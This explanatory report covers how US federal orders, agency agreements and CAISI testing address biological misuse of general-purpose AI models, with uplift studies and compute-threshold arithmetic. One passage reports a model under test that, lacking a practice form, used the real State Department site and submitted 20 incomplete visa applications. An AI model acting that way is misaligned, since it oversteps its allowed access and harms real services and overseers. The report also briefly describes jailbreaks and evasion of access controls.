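# How US and Chinese rules treat biological misuse by general-purpose AI models

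## Biological misuse of AI models, and how to tell whether a rule binds

A general-purpose AI model is one that people can use for many tasks, such as drafting letters or writing software. Most are large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large collections of text and respond to requests in ordinary language. That text includes life-science textbooks and research papers, so the models can also help with biology, and some of that help could be useful to someone who wants to cause harm. Biological misuse means using a model to help make, obtain or release a harmful pathogen or toxin. Laws and policy papers usually include it in a broader category, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

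Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading general-purpose models, and each country has its own controls on them. Some of these controls are laws with penalties, while others are agreements that a company can leave or advice that it can ignore. Both countries already criminalize biological weapons, whatever tools are used to make them, so the remaining question is what duties model developers have.

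### What a general-purpose model can contribute

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), describes general-purpose models as able to retrieve and combine scientific information, support the planning of experiments, write code and help with troubleshooting. None of these abilities is specific to weapons. A student whose cell cultures keep dying and a person with bad intentions may type the same question, and one can seldom tell from the wording alone which of them is asking. Unlike a search engine, a model lets the user describe what went wrong, upload a photograph and ask again. The user may therefore get part of the help that once had to come from an experienced colleague.

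A biological design tool learns from protein or DNA sequences instead of general text, and it produces a predicted structure or a new sequence. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its amino-acid sequence. Evo 2 was trained on about nine trillion base pairs of DNA and can generate very long DNA sequences. Researchers used Evo 2 and its predecessor to write complete genomes for phages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting phages were viable in the laboratory. Such tools offer little to someone who cannot frame a technical request, judge the output and do the laboratory work. An LLM might let more people attempt something already known, while a design tool might let people with skill and equipment do something new. As of September 2026, Chan and colleagues knew of no published study in which AI had designed a novel human pathogen from end to end and experiments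 had confirmed that it worked.

The distinction between general-purpose models and specialised tools is becoming less clear, because general-purpose models now work as agents, meaning programs that plan several steps and operate other software, which can include design tools. Claude, the general-purpose model of the US company Anthropic, has designed new protein binders (proteins that attach to a chosen target) on its own, and experiments validated them. The distinction still matters a good deal to a lawyer, because a rule for general-purpose models may miss specialised tools altogether. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. Of the tools that this analysis assessed in detail and classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source, so nobody controls who runs them.

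*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five potential cases of people trying to misuse a general-purpose model for biology, which it had found and disrupted over roughly the preceding nine months. In two of them, researchers wanted help enhancing dangerous viruses in order to study them, which is known as gain-of-function research. Anthropic took the cases as evidence that researchers associated with "state actors of concern" routinely get around its access controls, not as a sign of imminent attacks. It conceded that intent is difficult to establish when sophisticated users hide their motives.

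### Measuring uplift

Uplift is how much better a person does a task with a model than with other available resources, such as the internet. It depends on both the person and the model, which makes it hard to measure. A model can contain a lot of information about virology and still give no uplift if the same facts are easy to find online or the user cannot act on them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of specialised questions about laboratory troubleshooting, the leading model scored 43.8% and virologists working within their own areas scored 22.1%. The test didn't measure what a beginner could do with the model's answers. Two studies published in February 2026 did, and their results seem contradictory at first.

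*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a physical laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants had minimal laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Of these, 76 were given the internet alone, and 77 were given the internet plus the then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, participants worked without a teacher on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus in the trial is not known to cause disease, and laboratories use it to carry genes into cells.

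The researchers' main measure, chosen in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with LLMs did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain (P = 0.759).

The trial does not establish that the models were no help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without LLMs and 40% with them, but so few people finished in either group that, by their later estimate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. Some results hint at modest help. In cell culture, the growing of living cells, 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059), and the LLM group was ahead at 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing how low the completion rates were, the researchers also fitted a statistical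 model that pooled all five tasks. In that analysis, the estimated success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times as high with LLMs, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a slight hindrance and a more than twofold gain.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on tasks done entirely on a computer ("in silico"). Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions, with LLMs on one task and without them on the next. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and some programming experience, typically worked on one longer coding or design problem each, either with LLMs or without. The problems came from eight sets relevant to biosecurity, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest ones.

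Access to LLMs raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The study's headline figure, that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio; accuracy itself rose between three and four times. Novices with LLMs did better than those without on seven of the eight sets. On three of the four sets with expert scores, they also beat the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes a question and no LLM. Of the LLM users, 89.6% gave no indication of trouble getting past the models' safeguards. However, the results on six of the eight sets depend on those ten people, and some participants already had experience testing language models or writing prompts, so a less practised group might have got less out of the same systems.

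### Why the two results differ

Both studies used models of the same generation, from around the middle of 2025, so the explanation must lie mainly in the tasks. The computer study required only a correct answer, whereas participants in the laboratory then had to keep cells alive and free of contamination for weeks and finish three demanding tasks before time ran out. Biologists call this skill tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that comes from practice and is hard to write down. Consistent with this, participants in both groups named YouTube, where they could watch somebody do the work, as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM.

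Tacit knowledge may be only part of the explanation, though. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, a US research institute, re-analysed the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They looked at one core task that begins with a planning step that can be done entirely on a computer. The original trial had counted 56 of the 60 LLM users who reached that step as completing it correctly, but according to the notebooks, only 29 took a workable plan into the laboratory. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41%. Many of the others had failed, or were bound to fail, before their manual skill could make a difference, partly because the models gave them wrong advice. The 2026 models that the team examined no longer made several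 of these mistakes.

SecureBio has taken a side in this debate. Its staff also worked on the computer study, and *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), written on its behalf, argues that lack of laboratory experience is a weak safeguard. Still, the recount rests on what participants wrote down while working in the lab, and it changes what a policymaker can conclude from the trial. If much of the failure came from bad advice, better models would remove that part even if people's laboratory skills did not improve.

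In a third study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) worked with an Amazon team to evaluate a model before its release. Participants in the biological scenarios had taken at least one relevant college-level course but had not completed a degree in the subject. They drew up plans with or without the model, and specialists graded the plans without knowing which participants had used it. The study confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, not for biological ones. The developer was assessing its own product, and the study measured written plans rather than test answers or laboratory results. The three studies reached different results, which illustrates why Chan and colleagues warn against comparing uplift figures across such different designs.

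Models have advanced since the 2025 laboratory result, so it may not describe current ones. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that its model Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor "significant uplift". In November the company released Mythos 5.2, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its published account of trials with expert teams. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for another recent Anthropic model. However, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the company described "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the model. The company was testing its own system with expert users, so the results provide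 little direct evidence about novices.

Anthropic responded by offering one underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on biology, while organisations in fields such as biomedical research must apply for access to Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Whether a developer must restrict a model this way, test it for uplift, or report the results to a government depends on the jurisdiction's law and on the kind of document that contains the request.

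### The bodies that write the rules

Four organisations recur throughout. On the US side, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, develops measurement methods and technical guidance. It does not regulate AI and cannot fine developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests AI models, including on biology, under agreements with their developers. Bettelheim and Owens report increasing calls for the government to review new models and set safety standards in place of today's voluntary consultations.

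The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is China's main regulator of generative AI services. It issues binding measures, and certain public AI services must complete a registration procedure with it (*bei'an*, also translated as "filing"). TC260, China's national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, drafts the technical standards for the field and publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, a general policy document about AI risks.

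NIST and TC260 are comparable, since both are technical bodies and neither imposes penalties. The United States has no federal counterpart to the CAC, a regulator with its own powers. This accounts for much of the difference between the two systems, because a standard tends to matter more when such a regulator works alongside the committee that wrote it.

### How legal instruments rank

An instrument here is any official text a government uses to try to influence conduct. The types below run from strongest to weakest within each country.

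| Country | Instrument | Who issues it | Effect on a model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Statute | Congress or a state legislature | Binds every company within its terms |
| United States | Regulation | An agency, under a power that a statute grants | Binds, within the limits of that power |
| United States | Executive order | The President | Binds federal agencies; reaches companies only through some other legal power |
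| United States | Agreement | An agency and a company together | Binds at most the company that signs, on the agreed terms |
| United States | Guidance | An agency such as NIST | No duty |
| China | Statute | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binds every company within its terms |
| China | Departmental measures | The CAC or a ministry, often several jointly | Bind, within the limits of higher law |
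| China | GB standard | The national standards authorities | Binds |
| China | GB/T standard | The national standards authorities | A recommendation |
| China | Technical document | TC260 | No legal force of its own |
| China | Framework | TC260 | General recommendations |

The US instrument that newcomers most often misjudge is the executive order, which instructs the executive branch. If an order tells the Commerce Department to invite companies to submit their models, the department must send the invitation, but the companies may decline. An order can compel a private company only where it draws on a power the President already has, usually from a statute. The next president can also revoke an order with a signature, which no one can do to a statute. State laws in California and New York can bind a developer that does business there, even one with headquarters elsewhere, but a federal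 statute can override those laws.

Chinese titles can also mislead. A departmental measure with "interim" in its title binds in full until the authorities replace it. Departmental measures rank below the administrative regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet, which in turn rank below statutes. National standards labelled GB are mandatory, while those labelled GB/T are voluntary. GB abbreviates *guobiao*, "national standard", and the T comes from *tuijian*, "recommend". China's Standardization Law forbids companies to sell products or provide services that fail a mandatory standard, but only encourages them to adopt voluntary ones. TC260's technical documents rank below GB/T standards because they have not been through the procedure for national standards, although one may later serve as the basis for a GB/T standard.

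### Does it bind, and does it name biology?

What a developer must do about biological misuse depends mostly on two separate questions, which a reader can ask about any text, and not on the text's rank alone.

One question is whether the instrument binds. A control is mandatory if a law or regulation in force requires it and a breach has a legal consequence. This excludes bills, drafts, and laws that have not yet taken effect. A control is voluntary if it is a defined practice or agreement that a company may join or leave without breaking the law. It is aspirational if it states an aim or makes a recommendation but gives no one a specific duty. Voluntary and aspirational controls are easy to confuse. If a company agrees to give a government laboratory access to a model before release, an outsider can later find out whether it did, but a recommendation that developers "strengthen" their control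 of biological risk gives no way to tell when a developer has fallen short.

These labels describe the law, and practice can be stricter. TC260's standard on basic security requirements for generative AI services has the prefix GB/T, which marks it as a recommendation. But a company that wants to open a chatbot to the Chinese public generally has to register it, and the authorities use the standard to assess the application. The standard is therefore compulsory in practice for that company, which may lose access to the market if it ignores it. A firm that uses a model only internally needs no registration, so for that firm the standard is still only a recommendation. The legal label is "voluntary" in both cases, with a note on which companies can actually ignore the standard.

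The other question is whether the text mentions biology. Some instruments refer to pathogens, biological weapons or CBRN, while others use broad phrases such as "national security" or "unlawful content". A broad phrase may well cover help with a biological weapon, and a regulator may read it that way. But it neither requires developers to test for biological uplift nor specifies what result would be too high, and a company that never ran such a test could argue that nothing in the text required one.

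Whether a rule addresses biological misuse is a separate question from whether it binds developers. NIST's guidance on the misuse of dual-use models, which Gupta and colleagues drew on in designing their study, explicitly covers biological weapons but doesn't require developers to do anything. A departmental measure in China can bind every public chatbot in the country and prohibit whole categories of content without mentioning pathogens. A developer could comply fully with such a measure without ever testing its model on a virology question.

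## US federal orders: from compulsory reporting to voluntary early access

On October 30, 2023, President Biden issued an executive order creating a federal control on general-purpose models that bound companies and named biological weapons. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The White House has since relied on voluntary arrangements, and the main one depends on how well a model can attack computers.

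### The reporting duty of 2023

The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), usually known as Executive Order 14110, mostly gave instructions to federal agencies. Section 4.2 also applied to private companies, using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president prepare American industry to supply the national defence. The Act allows the president to obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to help administer the Act, expressly including information for studies of what US industry can produce.

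The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and is useful in many contexts. The model must also perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it does, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The definition's first example was a model that substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons. A model could meet the definition even if it had safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests.

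Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights (its trained parameters), how they protected the weights and the training process, and the results of red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or do harm. The order told NIST to write guidance for such tests, and companies would then report results based on it. Until the guidance existed, they had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on a short list of dangers. The first was lowering the barrier for "non-state actors" to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. The list also covered finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication.

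This duty to report was fairly limited. The interim wording covered only tests a company had already conducted, so a developer that had never tested its model on biology had no results to report. The explicit reference to biological weapons was also temporary, since the content of later reports would have depended on what NIST wrote. The section set no limit on a model's biological capability and gave no one the power to hold back a release.

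Other parts of the order dealt with biology at more length, but they bound only the government. The Department of Energy had to build tools to evaluate whether models could produce outputs that represent biological threats. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to assess how people might misuse AI to develop CBRN weapons, "with a particular focus on biological weapons", and to recommend how to regulate models that could be misused in this way.

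### Working out whether a training run crosses the threshold

A company cannot be sure what a model will be able to do before training it. The order therefore based the reporting duty on the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, which a company can calculate in advance. Until the Commerce Department defined other conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters.

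Take an imaginary language model with one trillion parameters (10^12), trained on 20 trillion tokens (2 × 10^13), where a token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which costs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The training software then works out how to adjust every parameter, at roughly twice that cost. The total is about six operations per parameter per token:

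6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

The run exceeds the general threshold by 20%, so the company has to report. If a multiplication followed by an addition counted as a single operation, however, the total would fall to 6 × 10^25, below the threshold. The order left the counting method open, but the Commerce Department's later draft rule specified that the pair counts as two operations.

The same arithmetic gives different answers for other imaginary models:

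| Model | Parameters | Training data | Operations | Threshold | Report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller language model | 400 billion | 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10^25 | 10^26 | No |
| Larger language model | 1 trillion | 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^26 | 10^26 | Yes |
| DNA model | 40 billion | 9 trillion base pairs | 2.2 × 10^24 | 10^23 | Yes |

These figures assume that a model uses every parameter to process every token. Many language models use only some of their parameters for each token, so only those active parameters are counted.

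The DNA model is trained on about as much data as Evo 2 was. Its training exceeds the biological threshold more than twentyfold but uses only about 2% of the operations needed to reach the general threshold. The lower threshold was therefore useful for catching biological design tools, but it did little to cover general-purpose models. Even a chatbot trained on every virology textbook would not be trained primarily on biological sequences, so only the higher threshold applied to it.

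The lower threshold was also hard to reconcile with the rest of the section. The definition of a dual-use foundation model required it to be useful "across a wide range of contexts", and a model that handles only DNA arguably is not. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*, a law firm's analysis, pointed out that the conditions for disclosure did not expressly include being a dual-use foundation model. But the items to be reported all concerned such models, so a developer whose DNA model crossed the threshold could still have disputed what it had to report.

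### The proposed Commerce rule

On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used an existing power to issue a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. The survey collected the information that section 4.2 called for, so these companies had to report before any new regulation existed. BIS keeps such answers confidential, and outsiders do not know what, if anything, the companies reported about biological weapons.

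In September 2024 BIS proposed a permanent reporting requirement in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal. A company planning a training run of more than 10^26 operations in the next six months would have to notify BIS by email at the next quarterly date. For example, a notice due on April 15 would cover plans up to October 15. BIS would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, with shorter deadlines for corrections and follow-up questions. A company that no longer had such activities would still have to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters. Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*, another law firm's commentary, warned that companies could face civil and criminal penalties for failing to comply.

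BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds, and that the work would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year. It noted that the order's minimum exceeded "all or virtually all" models then in use.

The draft rule mentioned biology less prominently than the order had. It repeated the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, including the CBRN example, and BIS's explanation of the rule listed biological red-team results among the information the government needed. But the regulation's list of topics for questions mentioned only "relevant" red-team testing and other information about safety or national security risks. BIS could still have asked about biology under those headings. It left the 10^23 threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences to a separate survey.

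Because its authority came from the Defense Production Act, BIS had to justify compulsory reporting as a matter of defence production. It reasoned that manufacturers of military equipment would want to build advanced models into their products, so the government needed to know who was making such models and whether the models were reliable and secure. BIS mentioned biological weapons last, saying that industry had to prepare in case adversaries or non-state actors misused the models to develop them.

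Whether the Act authorised the reporting duty was open to argument. A Mercatus Center paper observed that worries such as discrimination and job losses had driven the order, while its reporting duty drew on a Cold War-era defence law. However, the Act's wording on gathering information is broad, and the mandatory survey shows that the department was willing to use it. Morrison Foerster noted that a White House spokesperson had told MIT Technology Review that the mandate would be enforceable.

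BIS took comments on its draft reporting rule until October 11, 2024, but had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order that the rule was meant to carry out. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, an online edition of the federal code, records the revocation as section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, in a long list of cancelled orders. BIS does not appear to have revived the rule. Since a proposed rule has no legal force, no company ever owed a quarterly notice under it.

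As of December 2026, no federal statute or regulation requires developers of general-purpose models to report what their models can do in biology. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a July briefing for members of Congress, describes federal policy as largely based on voluntary evaluations and partnerships, and presents compulsory testing as an option Congress might consider. Some companies give CAISI access to their models by agreement, and several bills would go further. Compulsory disclosure remains in state law, which the federal government has sought to override. A future president could try to use the Defense Production Act again if Congress, which must periodically renew most of the Act's powers, has kept them in force.

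### The order of June 2, 2026

Trump addressed advanced models again in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which he signed on June 2, 2026. Most of the order concerns defending government and private computer systems, but Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to set up a process for examining new models.

The process starts with benchmarking, in which officials compare models on a fixed set of tests. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work. The classified tests assess "advanced cyber capabilities", and the agencies must decide what level of performance makes a model a "covered frontier model". The NSA director then determines whether a given model has reached that level, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science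 and technology adviser, the head of CISA and others. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The order also told the agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a company can ask the government whether a model in development meets the designation. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which the two sides can choose together. The Congressional Research Service gives critical infrastructure companies as an example. The release to partners may come well before the public gets the model, and if a company keeps a model entirely for its own use, there is no such release. The 2023 reporting duty applied when a company trained or planned to train a model, whether or not it ever released it.

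Section 3(c) bars anyone from reading Section 3 as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" on the development or release of new models. A company can decline to take part without violating the order.

Under the order, only cyber capability can make a model a covered frontier model. The words "biology", "pathogen" and "CBRN" do not appear anywhere in the text. The section on crime directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into or damage computers, and the three statutes it cites by number concern identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud. The order gives no role by name to the Department of Energy, which the 2023 order required to build tools for evaluating biological threats.

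The order lets the NSA director designate a model for exceptional hacking ability, regardless of how much biology it knows, so a model that gave beginners a great deal of help with dangerous laboratory work would not qualify if it were mediocre at finding software flaws. The most advanced general-purpose models tend to be strong in both areas, so the government may well get early access to the ones that matter most for biology. The order does not forbid officials to ask these models biological questions during the 30 days, although the conditions on "use" that come with access could. Any biological testing would be a by-product of a cyber designation, and the order does not require anyone to do it.

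In the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's response to the order, research director Brianna Rosen called the focus on cyber capabilities understandable but argued that designation should also take account of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, and of a model's ability to speed up research on its own. Otherwise the government might miss risks outside cyber. There is a case for starting with cyber, since software can run and score many of the relevant tests quickly, while the evidence on biological uplift has come from months of work with human participants. That would justify adding biology later, but it does not explain why the order does not instruct the agencies to prepare for it.

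Even for cyber risks, the Congressional Research Service sees possible gaps. Major developers may refuse to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find a problem. The Service also describes a shift from the safety concerns of the 2023 order, such as whether a model acts in line with human values, to security concerns such as cyberattacks.

### A framework that nobody outside can read

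The administration roughly met its 60-day deadline of August 1, 2026. Two days later, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that companies would discuss it at the White House the next day. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the official gave no details of its contents. By August 18, the White House had decided not to publish it, according to *AISN #79*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). CBS News reported that it was still unpublished on September 10, and the White House does not appear to have released it since.

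The secrecy makes it hard to tell how the framework treats biology. The order makes cyber capability the only trigger, but companies may have agreed to something broader, such as biological tests during the access period, or to less than the order suggests. Classifying the benchmark is easy to justify, because publishing it would help developers train for the test and might also help attackers. It is harder to see why the same reasoning should apply to the framework's basic terms, such as which companies have joined and what happens if one withdraws.

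The White House did publish its next agreement, an industry accord that it unveiled on September 29 along with another executive order (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The same article reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as the accord's signatories. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms for companies as "police yourselves". The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

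### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump then created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and in early October named four officials to lead it. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), and one of its stated aims is to prevent overregulation (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*). Clayton may allow the industry to set up its own organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

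The Force adopted its charter on October 15, 2026 (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). This started a 120-day period, ending on February 12, 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. At the same meeting, the Force agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) lists "biosecurity and dual-use applications" as one of the report's three areas, alongside cybersecurity and the control of models. This brings biology back into the White House's work on advanced models, though only as a subject for study. The White House said the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

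The Force's call for incident reports sounds much stronger. It came after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test, unable to load a practice copy of a government form, had found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the Force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. Its leaders warned that late notification and inadequate correction "will not be tolerated". Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, was assigned to design a reporting process.

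A task force without statutory authority cannot create a legal duty by using the word "must". In mid-October companies did not yet have a process to follow, so the call was closer to a statement of what the government wanted than to a defined voluntary scheme. It could become such a scheme once Michael's process is running. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, from the software vendor Emergent, reports that the Force had urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. If that is right, the Force is offering companies an incentive to report, which makes sense when it cannot compel them. However, an agency that promises restraint in its own enforcement still cannot stop a private plaintiff from using a candid report in court.

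It is also unclear how much biological misuse such reports would cover. On October 16, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The central term is "control incident", which means that an agent breaches its operator's limits by taking significant actions nobody instructed it to take. Hoefer explains that actions caused mainly by an outside adversary do not count. Most biological misuse therefore falls outside the definition, because the model gives dangerous help that a person has asked for. The Force's own process is meant to be broader and include jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards. That might cover some of the five potential misuse cases that Anthropic disclosed in September. Harmful advice obtained by asking an innocent-sounding question might not count as either a control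 incident or a jailbreak.

### Can voluntary access become compulsory in practice?

A company may be legally free to refuse the government and still feel that it has no choice. The best evidence for this is an episode that the Congressional Research Service mentions in passing, in which the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The briefing does not identify the legal power behind that demand, but other developers will have noticed it. They may regard 30 days of early access as a small concession to avoid the same treatment.

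The government is also a customer, so developers that want its business have a reason to cooperate. On June 5, three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to turn the September accord into binding regulation, so companies also have a reason to show that voluntary arrangements work. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the government's testing body, CAISI (now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

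The order's wording suggests otherwise, but it protects companies less than it may seem to. Section 3(c) governs only how to read section 3. It mentions licensing, preclearance and permits but not reporting, so it would not block a compulsory reporting duty based on another law. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers. It also declares that the order creates no right enforceable against the government, so a company under pressure could not sue based on section 3(c) alone. It would have to argue that officials had exceeded their powers under another law.

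Still, the US has nothing like China's registration system, which can make even a recommended standard compulsory in practice. American companies don't need such approval to open a chatbot to the public, and section 3(c) prevents agencies from using the order to require it. The pressure on American companies comes from individual decisions and commercial interests, and it can change with the administration's attitude. It is likely to be strongest for firms that sell to the government and weakest for a developer that has no federal contracts and publishes its model's weights.

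Early access is therefore legally voluntary, even if some companies would find it hard to refuse. Whether they could refuse matters less than it seems for biological misuse, because even if every major developer felt compelled to follow the order fully, the government would receive models that had crossed a cyber threshold, and developers would still not have to test them for biological uplift or report the results.

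## Testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The June 2026 order put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of measuring cyber capability but assigned no one to do the same for biology. The government tests what unreleased models can do in biology mainly through CAISI, under voluntary agreements with companies. CAISI is a small office not established by statute, so a Secretary of Commerce can change its name and priorities with an announcement, as one did in June 2025.

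### The change of name in June 2025

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023, shortly after President Biden signed his order on AI, and kept it after that order was revoked. On June 3, 2025, Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety", and announced a list of its duties. In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". The centre stayed inside NIST, and its agreements with developers remained voluntary.

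The statement keeps biology among CAISI's priorities, directing it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" seems meant to steer staff towards dangers that a test can reveal and away from broader social harms. CAISI also has to compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors in foreign models, and represent US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. It is therefore responsible both for measuring whether a model is dangerous and for arguing abroad against some kinds of regulation. The two jobs need not conflict in a biology test, but outsiders can't easily check whether they do because they see few of the results.

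The administration has since renamed the centre again, but its agreements and published evaluations carry the name CAISI received in 2025.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI more specific work on biology. It recommends that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose models) for national security risks, together with agencies that understand CBRN weapons and explosives. Its biosecurity section also recommends that CAISI build such evaluations with national security agencies and research institutions and keep them up to date.

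The firmest language in that passage concerns DNA. The plan would require every institution that receives federal research money to use suppliers of synthetic DNA that screen orders and verify customers, and it would enforce this requirement rather than rely on self-certification. It also proposes that suppliers share data about suspicious customers. Screening takes place when a digital design is about to be made into physical material, whichever model helped produce the design. On AI models, the plan lists actions for federal agencies but does not require any company to submit anything for testing.

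### Agreements with five developers

In August 2024 the institute announced its first agreements, memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after public release. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On May 5, 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes these as "expanded" collaborations that cover evaluation before release, assessment afterwards and other research.

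NIST has not published the text of the agreements, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company promises access to every major model or only to those it selects, how many days the testers get, or whether the renegotiation changed anything about biology. The May announcement does not mention Meta or Amazon, which also build large general-purpose models.

The agreements are voluntary: a company joins by choice and, as far as anyone outside can see, may leave.

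### One test from start to finish

Developers with agreements give CAISI access to new models before public release. CAISI may also examine models that are never released. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST does not appear to have given a later total.

The developer often supplies a version of its model with the safeguards reduced or removed. If the commercial version declines to answer a virology question, the tester learns that the refusal worked but not whether the model could have answered correctly. The model's ability matters because a user may later find a way around the refusal, or a thief may copy the weights and remove the safeguards. Testing both versions lets the government measure the model's ability and the strength of its safeguards separately.

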